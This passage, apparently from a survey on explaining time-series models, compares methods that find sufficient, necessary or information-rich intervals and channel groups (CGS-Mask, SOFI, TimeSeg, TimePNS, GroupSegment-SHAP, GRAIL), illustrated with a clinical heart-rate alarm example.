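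Suppose a patient's heart rate rises above 110 twice in twelve hours, at hours 3 and 4 and again at hours 9 and 10, and stays near 80 otherwise. One alarm fires if the heart rate is above 110 for two hours in a row, and another fires only if this happens twice. Both fire for this patient.

| Alarm | Only the early pulse kept | Only the early pulse removed | The early pulse is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One episode is enough | Fires | Fires | Sufficient but not necessary |
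| Two episodes are required | Silent | Silent | Necessary but not sufficient |

The same goes for the late pulse. Either pulse is sufficient for the one-episode alarm, so neither is necessary, and a faulty reading in one of them would not have changed the outcome.

A high reading can never turn either alarm off. For such a model, a set of readings is necessary exactly when it shares at least one reading with every sufficient set. For the one-episode alarm, a search for the smallest sufficient set would return the two readings of one whole pulse. A search for the smallest necessary set would also return two readings, but one from each pulse, such as hours 3 and 9.

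Trained networks return probabilities, so the definitions need some tolerance. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of inputs sufficient if keeping it leaves the average output within $\epsilon$ of the original. A set is necessary if removing it brings the average output within $\epsilon$ of what the model returns when every input is missing, which is a stricter test than a change of class.

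Both kinds of search also need a limit on size. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) observes that the whole input is always sufficient, which is why most studies look for the smallest sufficient set. The whole input is also necessary whenever replacing the whole series would change the prediction.

### Strips whose removal changes the output most

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CGS-Mask*, search for intervals whose removal has the largest effect. Their mask $M$ is a grid of zeros and ones in which the ones form strips. Each strip lies on one channel and has a starting time and a length. A 1 marks a cell for replacement, the reverse of the masks described earlier, and the replacement value can be the channel's mean or the average of neighbouring time steps. The perturbation error measures how much the output changes between the original input $X$ and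 the masked input $\hat X$. For a forecaster it is the squared difference between $f(X)$ and $f(\hat X)$, and for a classifier it is the cross-entropy

$$\Delta = -\sum_c f_c(X)\,\log f_c(\hat X)$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$. The best mask has the largest error. Nothing in the error penalises size, so the user sets the number of strips and the range of their lengths in advance.

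The search is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by recombining and altering them:

1. Create 100 random masks and place them on a 10-by-10 grid, so that each has neighbours.
2. Run the model on every masked input and compute the errors.
3. Change most of the masks. In the synthetic experiments, a mask undergoes crossover with probability 0.75, mutation with probability 0.1 and translation with probability 0.1.
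4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 500 generations and return the best mask.

Crossover combines a mask with a neighbour that does at least as well. It takes each strip from one of the two parents, more likely the one with the larger error. Mutation swaps one strip for a new random one. Translation slides a strip a few time steps earlier or later, which helps when the strip has the right channel and length but is slightly misplaced.

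Redundant evidence makes this search harder. With a single two-hour strip, no position silences the one-episode alarm, so all masks have the same error and the algorithm can't improve on any of them. With two strips placed at random on the heart-rate channel, about 15% of masks touch both episodes and silence the alarm. But breaking up each episode is enough, so a mask over hours 4–5 and 8–9 works as well as one over hours 3–4 and 9–10. The strips therefore show roughly where the evidence is, but not exactly where it starts and ends.

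Lu and colleagues tested CGS-Mask on synthetic grids of 50 time steps by 50 channels, where they knew which 125 or 250 cells the model used. The table compares CGS-Mask with Dynamask and with a version of CGS-Mask that searches over single cells instead of strips. A jump is a change of more than 0.1 in the mask between neighbouring time steps.

| Informative cells | Recall: Dynamask | Recall: single cells | Recall: strips | Jumps: Dynamask | Jumps: single cells | Jumps: strips |
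|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a few channels | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 83 | 27 | 14 |
| At a few time steps | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 95 | 79 | 35 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 123 | 105 | 58 |
| Random locations | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 146 | 143 | 70 |

Precision was at least 0.96 for all three. The large gap in recall between CGS-Mask and Dynamask comes partly from the measure, which averages recall over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A binary mask has the same recall at every threshold, but a graded mask that gave 0.5 to every correct cell and 0 to all others would score only 0.5, even though it separates the cells perfectly. The single-cell version is a fairer comparison because it is also binary, and the strips improve on its recall by 0.04 to 0.06.

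The strip lengths also suited the data. Lu and colleagues used lengths of 3 to 5 where the evidence covered five time steps, and 6 to 10 where it covered 25. With a real record, nobody knows beforehand how many time steps the evidence covers. On real data they used enough strips to cover about 10% of the cells, which for intensive-care records meant 35 strips of 2 to 6 hours.

On those records, the perturbation error was 0.084 with strips, 0.082 with single cells and 0.072 with Dynamask. Strips also came slightly ahead of single cells on the other three real datasets. A perfect search over single cells could never do worse than one over strips, because any arrangement of strips is also an arrangement of single cells. Strips probably did better because they leave fewer arrangements to try, which makes a good one easier to find. In these tests, the more readable format, which people also preferred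 in a survey by Lu and colleagues, did not weaken the measured effect.

### Ranking intervals by cumulative damage

CGS-Mask doesn't identify which of its strips matters most. *Sparseness-optimized feature importance for time series classification* (2026) introduces SOFI, which ranks intervals so that removing them in order, without restoring any, degrades the model's performance as fast as possible. Ideally, experts supply the intervals, so SOFI searches for their best order rather than their boundaries.

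The method comes with a proof that the best ranking is unique under modularity, which usually means that the damage from removing several intervals equals the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. The best ranking then runs from the most damaging interval to the least, and only equal effects could produce a tie. SOFI's second proof shows that several rankings can be optimal without modularity.

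The redundant pulses violate the assumption. If the twelve hours are divided into six two-hour intervals, removing any one interval leaves the one-episode alarm on, so each interval's separate effect is zero. Removing both pulses turns the alarm off. Any ranking with the two pulses in the first two places is therefore optimal, and 48 of the 720 possible rankings meet this condition. The order of the two pulses is arbitrary, as is the order of the other four intervals, but a reader who sees only one ranking would naturally take first place to mean greater importance.

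With only six intervals, one can check for such ties by running the model on all 64 combinations.

In simulations, SOFI's explanations were up to 16 times more faithful and 1.4 times sparser than those of competing methods, and equally robust. Faithfulness tests usually remove the top-ranked intervals and measure the damage. If this one did, SOFI had an advantage, because it optimises nearly the same quantity.

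### Intervals that carry the most information

Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TimeSeg*, search for intervals with the highest joint mutual information with the prediction. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Papernotes' *TimeSeg*, a machine-written summary of the paper, gives the objective as

$$\max\; I(Y; X_{s_1},\dots,X_{s_K}) - \lambda J(s_1,\dots,s_K)$$

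where $Y$ is the model's prediction, $X_{s_k}$ is the data in interval $s_k$, and $J$ grows with the complexity of the explanation. Choosing all $K$ intervals at once would be a very large search. The chain rule of information theory splits the joint quantity into a sum:

$$I(Y; X_{s_1},\dots,X_{s_K}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} I(Y; X_{s_k} \mid X_{s_1},\dots,X_{s_{k-1}})$$

Each term is the information that one more interval adds to those already chosen, so a program can pick the intervals one after another.

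A neural network called the policy chooses each interval in two steps. It picks a starting time, then an end no earlier than the start. Twelve hours contain 78 possible intervals, but choosing this way means the policy never has more than 12 options at once. The policy takes the whole series as input, while the classifier receives only the chosen intervals, with the mean in place of everything else.

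According to Papernotes, the reward for interval $s_k$ is the improvement in the classifier's log-probabilities minus a penalty for length:

$$R_k = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p(y \mid s_1,\dots,s_k) - \log p(y \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})\big] - \lambda\,\frac{\text{length of } s_k}{T}$$

The average is weighted by the probability the classifier gives each class $y$ on the complete series. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy towards choices with a higher total reward. The search stops after five intervals, or earlier if the improvement is at most 30% of the current cross-entropy, which measures how far the classifier still is from its original answer.

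In the two-pulse example, suppose the one-episode alarm returns a probability of 0.95 when its condition holds and 0.05 otherwise, and that the replacement value is 80. Keeping only the early pulse raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95, which improves the search's score by 2.65 before the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the penalty for keeping two of twelve hours is 0.05. Adding the late pulse would bring no further improvement, so the search stops with one pulse. CGS-Mask with two strips would mark part of each pulse.

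When the rewards are added up, the intermediate log-probabilities cancel, leaving only the improvement from an empty series to the final selection. The objective therefore rewards finding intervals that are sufficient for the classifier's prediction. The classifier is never run on the series with only the chosen intervals removed.

The stopping rule can fail when pieces of evidence matter only in combination. Under the two-episode alarm, selecting either pulse alone brings no improvement, so the search would stop before finding the other. The policy could still learn to select hours 3 to 10 as a single interval, but that interval would include the four ordinary hours between the pulses. Trained classifiers often respond a little to partial evidence, which would make the problem less severe.

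A simpler option is to pick the most informative piece at each step without planning ahead. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* does this for individual features, as an alternative to reinforcement learning. In the two-episode alarm, neither pulse is more informative on its own than an ordinary hour, so such a method would not favor either one unless it considered intervals long enough to contain both.

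Kim and colleagues report that TimeSeg's intervals match or surpass those of existing methods on downstream tasks. According to Papernotes, a machine-written summary, TimeSeg's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.739 on MIT-ECG, a set of heartbeat recordings with known evidence. The runner-up, TimeX++, scored 0.593. In the same summary, keeping only the selected intervals lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.70 points, compared with 23.51 for the next-best method. These figures need checking against the paper. Even if they are exact, the second test favours TimeSeg because the method is rewarded for preserving the prediction.

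Papernotes describes the main method as single-channel, with an extension to several channels explored only in an appendix. Running the policy separately on each channel isn't enough, because the information in one interval can depend on which intervals the classifier sees on the other channels. CGS-Mask handles this more easily because each of its strips already has a channel and the model receives all the strips together.

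### Requiring both at once

A third objective is to find intervals that are both sufficient and necessary. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, define these properties as probabilities, because they draw the replacement values at random from a normal distribution fitted to the training data. Let $A$ be the event that keeping only the selected part preserves the predicted class, and $B$ the event that removing it changes the class. Then

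$$\mathrm{PS} = P(A \mid B), \qquad \mathrm{PN} = P(B \mid A), \qquad \mathrm{PNS} = P(A \text{ and } B)$$

If replacement readings are always near 80, the early pulse has a PNS of 0 under the one-episode alarm, because removing it never silences the alarm. Both pulses together have a PNS of 1, but the whole series does too, so a size limit is still needed. The smallest selection with a PNS of 1 has three readings, such as hours 3, 4 and 9. It keeps one complete episode and breaks up the other, so a nurse shown this explanation would reasonably ask why hour 10 is missing.

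Ma and colleagues use an ECG of a heart attack to illustrate why necessity matters. The trace shows a raised stretch, called ST elevation, in some leads and a lowered stretch in the opposing leads. In their example, keeping either sign alone preserves the diagnosis, and removing the elevation changes it while removing the lowered stretch does not. These claims are consistent only if the rest of the trace counts against the diagnosis, because removing the elevation leaves the lowered stretch, which was enough on its own.

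Their method, TimePNS, doesn't maximise PNS directly, because that would take too much computation. It has two stages:

1. A network called the extractor learns to produce masks that preserve the classifier's output. Penalties keep the masks sparse and discourage jumps between neighbouring time steps. Another network learns hidden factors behind the series and how each factor affects the others over time.
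2. The program changes one hidden factor at one time step, carries the effect forward, turns the result back into a series and records how far the probability of the original class falls. These drops train a gate, which tells the extractor which factors the prediction needs.

Changing factors one at a time brings back the problem of redundancy. If a change to the early pulse leaves the late one intact, the one-episode alarm keeps firing and the recorded drop is zero. The same happens when only the late pulse changes. The gate would then assign no importance to either pulse, although removing both silences the alarm. The method can avoid this only if a single factor affects both pulses. It also produces a smoothed mask of cells, which can contain isolated cells as well as intervals.

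On three synthetic datasets, TimePNS had the highest area under the precision-recall curve. On one of them, which combines several patterns over several channels, it scored 0.746, against 0.688 for TimeX, an explainer that searches only for sufficient masks. TimePNS had lower recall than TimeX on two of the three datasets, as one would expect from a method that discards evidence it classes as redundant.

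A recording from an epilepsy dataset is the best real example of the difference between the two properties. TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS each selected half the recording, and each half preserved the prediction. Removing TimeX's half lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, so the other half was also sufficient, like the second pulse. Removing the halves chosen by TimeX++ and TimePNS lowered the confidence by 0.514 and 0.740.

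### Cost and access to the model

| Method | What the search optimises | What someone sets in advance | Access to the model | Work for a new series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGS-Mask | Change in output after removal | Number and lengths of strips | Outputs | 10,000 to 50,000 queries |
| SOFI | Speed of cumulative damage | Preferably the intervals | Outputs | A search over rankings |
| TimeSeg | Information kept, minus a length penalty | Penalty, stopping threshold, maximum number of intervals | Class probabilities | A few queries, after training |
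| TimePNS | Preserved prediction, adjusted for necessity | Target sparsity, penalties | Gradients during training | One pass through its networks, after training |

CGS-Mask begins a new search for every series. With 100 masks and 100 generations, an intensive-care record takes 10,000 queries, which ran in about five seconds on Lu and colleagues' hardware. The synthetic grids took 50,000 queries and 20 to 24 seconds. That is fast enough for a doctor reviewing one case, but the queries would be expensive if the model belonged to a company that charged for each one.

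TimeSeg trains a policy on many series beforehand, and then needs at most seven queries for a new one: the complete series, the empty series and up to five selections. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) also uses a learned policy, instead of a separate optimisation for each series, for the related task of finding a changed series that the classifier puts in a different class. A learned policy is worthwhile when there are many predictions to explain, but the owner has to retrain it whenever the classifier changes, and it may choose badly for a patient unlike those in the training data.

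Training TimePNS adjusts the extractor by passing gradients through the classifier, although Ma and colleagues describe the classifier as a black box. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs therefore can't use the method. Ma and colleagues say that repeatedly changing the hidden factors is its most computationally demanding part.

Someone who is free to choose the classifier can avoid the search. *INSHAPE* (2026) describes a classifier that bases each prediction only on a few non-overlapping intervals, on average 2.4 per series in one public archive and 1.5 in another. These intervals are sufficient by design because the classifier uses nothing else. A hospital that already relies on another model would still have to search for the intervals that matter to that model.

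### Intervals that fool the model

A search can also succeed by exploiting a flaw in the model. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn about this when a program searches for changes to a series that would alter its predicted class. If the program can change any value, it tends to find meaningless noise that happens to cross the classifier's decision boundary. Interval searches have less freedom because they choose which measurements to replace but not the replacement values, though the replacement can still create a pattern.

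Suppose a network has learned to fire when the heart rate rises by at least 25 beats within an hour. A patient's heart rate stays at 110 through hour 10 and jumps to 140 at hour 11. If a search keeps only hours 5 to 8 and sets the rest to 80, it creates a rise of 30 at hour 5, and the network fires. Hours 5 to 8 therefore pass the test for sufficiency, although the heart rate was constant during them and the network fired on the original series because of the jump at hour 11.

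Methods that score a fixed set of intervals can make the same mistake, but a search is more likely to report it. CGS-Mask compares up to 50,000 masked inputs and returns the one that produces the most extreme response. If even a few produce a strong response by accident, the search will favour them. A longer search improves the error but is also more likely to find such accidents.

Zheng and colleagues try to prevent this in their version of TimeX++. A generator turns the masked input into a complete series, and a penalty keeps these series close to the distribution of real data. When the aim is to change the class, another penalty discourages changes outside the mask. This should rule out many absurd inputs. But the generator also learns to produce series that the classifier puts in the desired class, so it could add evidence that the selected interval lacks.

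A precaution that takes less computation is to test the selected interval again with replacement values that the search did not use. In the example, replacing the other hours with 110 instead of 80 leaves a flat line. The network does not respond to it, so hours 5 to 8 were sufficient only with the artificial jump.

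## Intervals that cover several channels

When a monitor records several channels, an interval can cover all of them, only one, or a group of related channels. The choice matters most when a model reacts to a combination, such as a fast heart rate with falling blood pressure.

### The alarm with blood pressure

Suppose the alarm now fires when at least three of the four hours from 5 to 8 have both a heart rate above 110 and a blood pressure below 115. The first patient meets both conditions at exactly three of these hours (5, 7 and 8), so the alarm fires. The monitor has a third channel, the pulse rate from a finger clip, which closely follows the heart rate. The alarm does not use this channel. The replacement values are 80 for both rates and 120 for blood pressure.

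The table gives the Shapley values for hours 5 to 8. Everything outside these hours scores 0.

| Players | Scores |
|---|---|
| Single cells | 1/6 for each of the six cells that meet a condition |
| One interval across all channels | 1 |
| One interval per channel | Heart rate 1/2, blood pressure 1/2, pulse 0 |
| Heart rate grouped with pulse | Group 1/2, blood pressure 1/2 |
| Heart rate grouped with blood pressure | Group 1, pulse 0 |

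An interval across all channels shows when the evidence occurred, but a clinician can't tell from it that the finger clip was irrelevant. Separate intervals for each channel identify the two that mattered, but as with single readings, their Shapley values don't show that the alarm needs both. Grouping heart rate with blood pressure keeps the episode together and leaves out the pulse, though the group's single score doesn't show this requirement either. Grouping heart rate with pulse is worse than using separate intervals because it separates heart rate from blood pressure and includes the pulse in a score to which it contributed nothing.

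Separate intervals can also have boundaries that don't line up. If the software cuts blood pressure after hour 7 instead of hour 8, the alarm needs two blood-pressure intervals and one heart-rate interval, and each gets 1/3. Blood pressure's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the patient and the alarm are the same. But separate boundaries work well when one channel changes later than another. If blood pressure falls two hours after the heart rate rises, a shared interval that covers both changes has to include hours when blood pressure is still normal.

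Some methods divide only one of the two axes. In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) let the user choose whether each player is one time step across all sensors, one sensor over the whole window, or a predefined group of sensors over the whole window. They explained an attack detector for a water-treatment plant with 44 active sensors in six treatment stages. Using the stages as players gives only 64 combinations. However, the operator can learn which stage or which second mattered, but not which stage mattered at which second. This loses little because the windows are only ten seconds long.

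*A novel application of Shapley values for large multidimensional time-series data* (2024) explains a network that classifies peaks in DNA profiles, where each dye has its own channel. The method scores whole channels first, splits only the most influential ones into shorter intervals, and repeats. This saves computation, but a channel containing stretches with positive and negative effects that cancel out could score near zero and be dropped at the first step.

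An older approach builds weights for both time and channel into the classifier. The network in *Explainable Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Hsieh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) learns a weight $\beta_t$ for each interval and a weight $\alpha_{i,t}$ for each channel within it. The product $\beta_t\alpha_{i,t}$ determines how much that channel's features in that interval contribute to the summary the network uses to classify. The product doesn't measure how the output would change if those features were removed, and it is available only for networks with this design.

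### How GroupSegment-SHAP forms its players

Kim and Park presented GroupSegment-SHAP in November 2026 at CIKM, an information and knowledge management conference. The method derives both the channel groups and the intervals from data, and each player is one group over one interval.

The grouping uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For each channel $d$, the software takes $n$ readings from the training data, at most 3,000, and fills an $n \times n$ matrix $\mathbf{K}_d$ with the similarity of every pair of readings. The similarity is 1 for equal readings and close to 0 for very different ones. Two channels depend on each other if moments that look alike on one channel also tend to look alike on the other:

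$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X_d, X_{d'}) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{H}\mathbf{K}_d\mathbf{H}\mathbf{K}_{d'}), \qquad \mathbf{H} = \mathbf{I} - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Multiplying by $\mathbf{H}$ subtracts averages, and the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. Unlike ordinary correlation, HSIC can detect a relation that changes direction, such as when one channel is high whenever another is very low or very high. But it compares readings taken at the same time step, so it may miss a fall in blood pressure that always comes two hours after a rise in heart rate.

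Spectral clustering then groups channels that depend strongly on one another. The number of groups comes from the largest gap between the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the HSIC scores. The method uses the same groups for every series it explains.

The intervals come from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which the software computes separately for each group in each new series. For a possible cut with readings $x$ before it and $y$ after it,

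$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where $k$ is the similarity of two readings and the bars are averages over pairs. The result is near 0 if both sides have the same distribution, and near 2 if each side is uniform and they have nothing in common. The software accepts a cut if the value is higher than 95% of what random shuffling produces. It then searches the two parts in the same way, until no cut is significant or the pieces become too short or too many.

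MMD ignores the order of the readings on each side. If an oscillation speeds up without changing its height, the distribution of readings stays about the same, so MMD gives the software no basis for a cut there.

Every cell belongs to exactly one block. To remove a block, the method replaces each reading in it with that channel's mean. It estimates the Shapley values from random orders of the blocks. A ten-second ECG with 12 leads has 12,000 cells but about 32 blocks on average. For one forecast made before a sharp fall in the S&P 500, the three strongest blocks were two moving averages over the last seven trading days (−0.009), the dollar index and oil price together over the last five (−0.006), and gold over the last five (+0.005).

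Kim and Park find that the groups broadly match what is known in each field. On the ECGs, for example, HSIC paired the neighbouring chest leads V2 with V3 and V4 with V5. Other groups are harder to explain. The day's highest share price is in a group of its own, apart from the opening, lowest and closing prices, and a transformer's load is in a different group from its "scaled load".

### Deletion scores and synthetic recovery

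Kim and Park tested the method on four tasks, each with a recurrent network that reads the series in both directions. The deletion test replaces the highest-scored cells step by step with channel means and measures how much the model's error rises. A higher test score means a larger rise, and test scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and task | Channels | GroupSegment-SHAP | Best competitor |
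|---|---|---|---|
| HAR: physical activity from a phone's sensors | 9 | 3.955 | 3.453 (SequenceSHAP) |
| ETTm1: a transformer's load one hour ahead | 7 | 26.524 | 24.411 (TSHAP) |
| PTB-XL: normal or abnormal ECG | 12 | 0.171 | 0.132 (SequenceSHAP) |
| S&P500: next day's return | 11 | 0.0000594 | 0.0000370 (SequenceSHAP) |

GroupSegment-SHAP also had the highest scores on all four datasets with two newer kinds of network, a Transformer and Mamba, though its lead on the ECGs with Mamba was only 1.287 to 1.257. All the methods used the same replacement values, so the test didn't favour GroupSegment-SHAP in that respect. The main ECG classifier was right in only 75.7% of cases, so its results are less informative about models that doctors might use.

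The method isn't always fast. An ECG took 2.4 seconds, compared with 0.25 for WindowSHAP's fixed windows and 29.7 for TimeSHAP.

Deletion scores can't establish whether a method found the right region, so Kim and Park also generated series of 100 time steps and 12 channels in which they knew the right region. One or two blocks determined the target, and some series also contained correlated blocks that had no effect on it. Kim and Park scored each method by dividing the number of cells in both the true and the highlighted region by the number in either. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.403 and the runner-up, SequenceSHAP, averaged 0.324. Kim and Park warn that this test may favour their design, because the true patterns were groups of channels over intervals. Even with that possible advantage, an overlap of 0.403 is modest. When they compared whole players instead of cells, the lead shrank to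 0.538 against 0.503.

### Which part of the method helps

An ablation on ETTm1 removed the channel groups, the MMD cuts or both. The fixed windows matched the number of intervals that MMD produced.

| Channels | Intervals | Deletion score | Average number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC groups | MMD cuts | 25.86 | 23.84 |
| HSIC groups | Fixed windows | 23.25 | 23.84 |
| Separate | MMD cuts | 18.15 | 41.41 |
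| Separate | Fixed windows | 20.79 | 41.41 |

The MMD cuts raised the score by 2.61 with channel groups but lowered it by 2.64 without them, so without groups the data-driven cuts did worse than fixed windows. In this experiment the cuts helped only when combined with the groups, although Kim and Park conclude that both components contribute.

A likely explanation is that the boundaries don't line up across channels. When each channel has its own MMD cuts, an episode that involves several channels can be split at a different hour in each, as happened with blood pressure in the example. Fixed windows mostly split the channels at the same hours. The number of cuts can't be the reason, because both versions have about six intervals per group or channel.

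The effect of the cuts is also uncertain. On ETTm1, the full method scored 25.86 in this ablation, 26.52 in the main comparison and 28.34 in a comparison of groupings. These differences are about as large as the effect of the cuts, and the paper reports no spread for the ablation.

The gain from grouping is larger, at 7.71 with MMD cuts and 2.46 with fixed windows. Part of it could come from having 24 players instead of 41, since the same number of queries then gives more precise scores. But fewer players alone are unlikely to explain the gain, because in another experiment random groups did worse than no groups on all four datasets, even though there were as many random groups as HSIC groups. On ETTm1, random groups scored 16.2, no groups 22.1, groups based on ordinary correlation 24.1 and HSIC groups 28.3.

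Menadjiev and colleagues also tested the cuts, though not deliberately, when they reimplemented GroupSegment-SHAP and ran it on single-channel heartbeats, where there is nothing to group. On data from two ECG databases, it scored 0.453 for faithfulness with generated replacements and 0.335 with spliced ones, below WindowSHAP's 0.625 and 0.506. So MMD cuts did worse than fixed windows here too, as in the ungrouped half of the ablation.

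### Three ECG leads, age and sex

In GRAIL, the method of Menadjiev and colleagues, each region belongs to one ECG lead, so channels aren't grouped. The scores of a lead's regions add up to a total for that lead. Menadjiev and colleagues compared explanations for two classifiers that detect a thickened left ventricle, one using three leads (I, II and V1) and the other using only lead II.

| | Lead II only | Three leads |
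|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, annotated regions | 0.659 | 0.735 |
| Faithfulness, discovered regions | 0.454 | 0.511 |
| Time per explanation, annotated regions | 2.4 seconds | 94.4 seconds |

The gain was measured on only 20 examples, and the two columns show results for different models. The gain may occur because a classifier with more leads is easier to explain, rather than because GRAIL explains the same classifier better.

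The runtime rose 39-fold. Menadjiev and colleagues expected roughly quadratic growth because the number of players "roughly triples", but by their own count it rises only from 64 to 104, and even tripling would explain only a ninefold increase. Computing time is therefore a serious obstacle to using the method on all 12 leads.

V1 received 39.8% of the total absolute score, lead I 36.6% and lead II 23.5%. This fits a standard voltage criterion for the condition, which uses V1 but not lead II. The scores agree with cardiology but may not reflect what the classifier uses, and V1's share is only slightly larger than lead I's.

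A patient's age has no position in time, but it can still be a player. Age usually outranked every ECG region. It moved the log-odds of the model's answer up or down by 1.66 on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about five, while the QRS complex moved them by 1.43. Age and sex together received 24.8% of the total absolute score. Adding them as players barely changed the measured faithfulness of the signal's scores, from 0.598 to 0.597.

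Menadjiev and colleagues checked the result for age without Shapley values. Replacing only the patient's age with the median changed the log-odds by 1.15 on average, close to age's average signed score of 1.27. They also built synthetic data with three extra variables whose roles they knew. The two useful variables had average scores of 0.50 and 0.39, and the irrelevant one had an average score of 0.06, which was within its margin of error.

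The irrelevant variable's average absolute score was still 0.25, because absolute values let noise build up. In the ECG model, sex had an average absolute score of 0.24 but a signed average of only 0.07. These scores are weak evidence that the model relies on sex.

### Groups that change over time

GroupSegment-SHAP estimates its channel groups once, from all the training data. Heart rate and blood pressure might be loosely related in resting patients but closely related in bleeding patients. If most of the training data come from resting patients, grouping by HSIC may separate the two channels even for bleeding patients.

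Kim and Park tried recomputing the groups within each interval, on synthetic data where both the dependence and the relevant channels change partway through. The overlap with the true region rose from 0.531 to 0.545, and each explanation took 70% longer. The spread was 0.053 for fixed groups and 0.020 for recomputed ones, so the gain may be due to chance. Another drawback of recomputing is that a short interval contains few readings from which to estimate dependence.

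In forecasting, the relations between channels also depend on how far ahead the forecast is. In *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) listed the ten channels most correlated with each channel's future values in a traffic dataset. The lists for one step ahead and for 48 steps ahead shared almost no channels. A grouping of channels that suits the first step of a forecast may therefore be a poor choice for later steps such as the last.

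### Dependence that the model does not use

HSIC measures how channels behave in the data, without querying the model. In the running example, the pulse follows the heart rate more closely than blood pressure does, so HSIC would probably group pulse with heart rate, even though the alarm combines heart rate with blood pressure.

There is still a good argument for grouping channels by dependence. Suppose that the pulse is an exact copy of the heart rate and that blood pressure is independent of both. With fixed replacement values, heart rate and blood pressure get 1/2 each and the pulse gets 0. If the method instead replaces missing readings with their expected values given the remaining ones, it can reconstruct the heart rate from the pulse. Either rate is then enough, so heart rate and pulse get 1/6 each and blood pressure gets 2/3. If the two rates are grouped as one player, that player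 gets 1/2 under both rules.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove in general that the two kinds of calculation give the same group scores when groups are independent of each other. This is useful because people disagree about which calculation is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue against using the remaining inputs to fill in missing ones, while *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) defends each choice for its own purpose. But the calculations agree because the group score leaves out the detail they disagree on. The group's score of 1/2 doesn't show that the alarm never reads the finger clip, which a technician with a faulty clip needs to know.

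Trained forecasters can also rely on channels in ways that the data don't predict. Choi, Park and Cho ranked channels by their correlation with a target, and again by how much a forecaster's error grew when a channel's history was replaced with one from a different sample. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.022. The rankings from three forecasters also barely matched, with median correlations between −0.09 and 0.10. This is only indirect evidence about HSIC groups, which are based on relations among the inputs and not with a target, but HSIC would give all three forecasters the same groups.

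Large pretrained forecasters also differ in how well they use other channels. In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) made the target an exact delayed copy of another channel. Adding that channel's history to the target's greatly improved Chronos-2's forecasts but barely improved those of four other models. In another test, however, adding duplicates of an informative channel steadily increased Chronos-2's average error, even though the duplicates contained no new information.

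Scoring each channel separately can miss the effect that several channels have together. On electricity data, Choi, Park and Cho replaced the history of every channel except the target, and the squared error at the end of the forecast rose by 53%. Replacing one channel at a time raised it by 0.03% on average. The forecaster evidently relied on the other channels in combination.

An alternative is to group inputs by how the model combines them. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, look for the partition $\Pi$ of the inputs that minimises

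$$\Big(f(x) - \sum_{S\in\Pi} v(S)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{S\in\Pi} \frac{|S|(|S|-1)}{2}$$

where $v(S)$ is the output with only the inputs in $S$ present, measured from an empty input. The first term is large if the partition separates inputs that work together. The second charges $\lambda$ for every pair that shares a group, since one group with everything in it would otherwise always win.

Take the three channels over hours 5 to 8 as inputs, with an output of 1:

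| Partition | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 1 | 0 |
| Heart rate with pulse | 1 | $\lambda$ |
| Heart rate with blood pressure | 0 | $\lambda$ |
| All together | 0 | $3\lambda$ |

For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the best partition groups heart rate with blood pressure, as the alarm does. To avoid trying every partition, Xu and colleagues first test each pair for a significant average interaction, then allow only groups connected by chains of interacting pairs. They acknowledge that this can miss a pair whose interactions average out to zero. The method is designed for general inputs, not time series, and it needs intervals to start from. It needs many queries for each prediction. It can also return different groups for two patients, which makes the patients' explanations harder to compare.

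A fair comparison of the two kinds of grouping would need data in which the evidence lies only in a combination of channels. Such data appear to be scarce. *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (2026) examined 373 long anomalies from eight public benchmarks. In the main analysis, every anomaly that disturbed the relation between channels was also visible on a single channel. A detector trained on these benchmarks may not need to combine channels, in which case an explanation that scores each channel separately loses little.

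## What replaces an interval when it is removed

A method that removes an interval has to put something in its place. Cutting hours 5 to 8 out of a twelve-hour patient record would put hour 9 directly after hour 4 and leave the series too short. Most models don't accept series of varying length or empty cells, as Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) point out in *timeXplain*. Even a model designed for gaps may respond to them, because a missing reading can mean that the nurse saw no reason to take one. Any number put in the gap counts as a measurement. For example, a heart rate of 0 means cardiac arrest, and a heart rate of 80 means a calm patient. A time series therefore has no natural "off" state, and Schlegel and colleagues also concede that values without information are hard to find for time series.

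A long gap is harder to fill than a single cell. Suppose the heart rate changes by a random amount every hour, with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 8$ beats per minute. If $n$ readings are missing between two known ones, the standard deviation of the $k$-th missing reading is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{n+1}}$$

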